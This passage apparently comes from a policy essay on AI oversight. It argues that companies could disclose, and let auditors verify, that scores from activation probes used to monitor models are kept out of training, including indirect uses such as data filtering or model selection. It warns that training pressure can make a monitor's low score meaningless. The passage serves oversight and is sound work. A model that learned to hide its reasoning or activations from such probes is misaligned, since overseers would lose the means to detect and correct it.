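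Disclosing the information in the last row of the table would carry the least risk. Knowing that a company keeps a probe's score out of training doesn't help a user get past the probe, but without that information an outsider can't tell how much a low score means. No leading laboratory appears to have made a general public commitment to keep its probes out of training, although *Loss of Oversight* recommends something close to it. Even a company that intends to do so may fail. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite numerous incidents in which developers accidentally put training pressure on models' written reasoning, and the same could happen with activations. A useful statement would therefore also cover indirect uses, such as filtering training data with a probe or choosing between versions of a model by their scores. A company could make that statement, and let an auditor check it against the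 training records, without revealing how the probe works.
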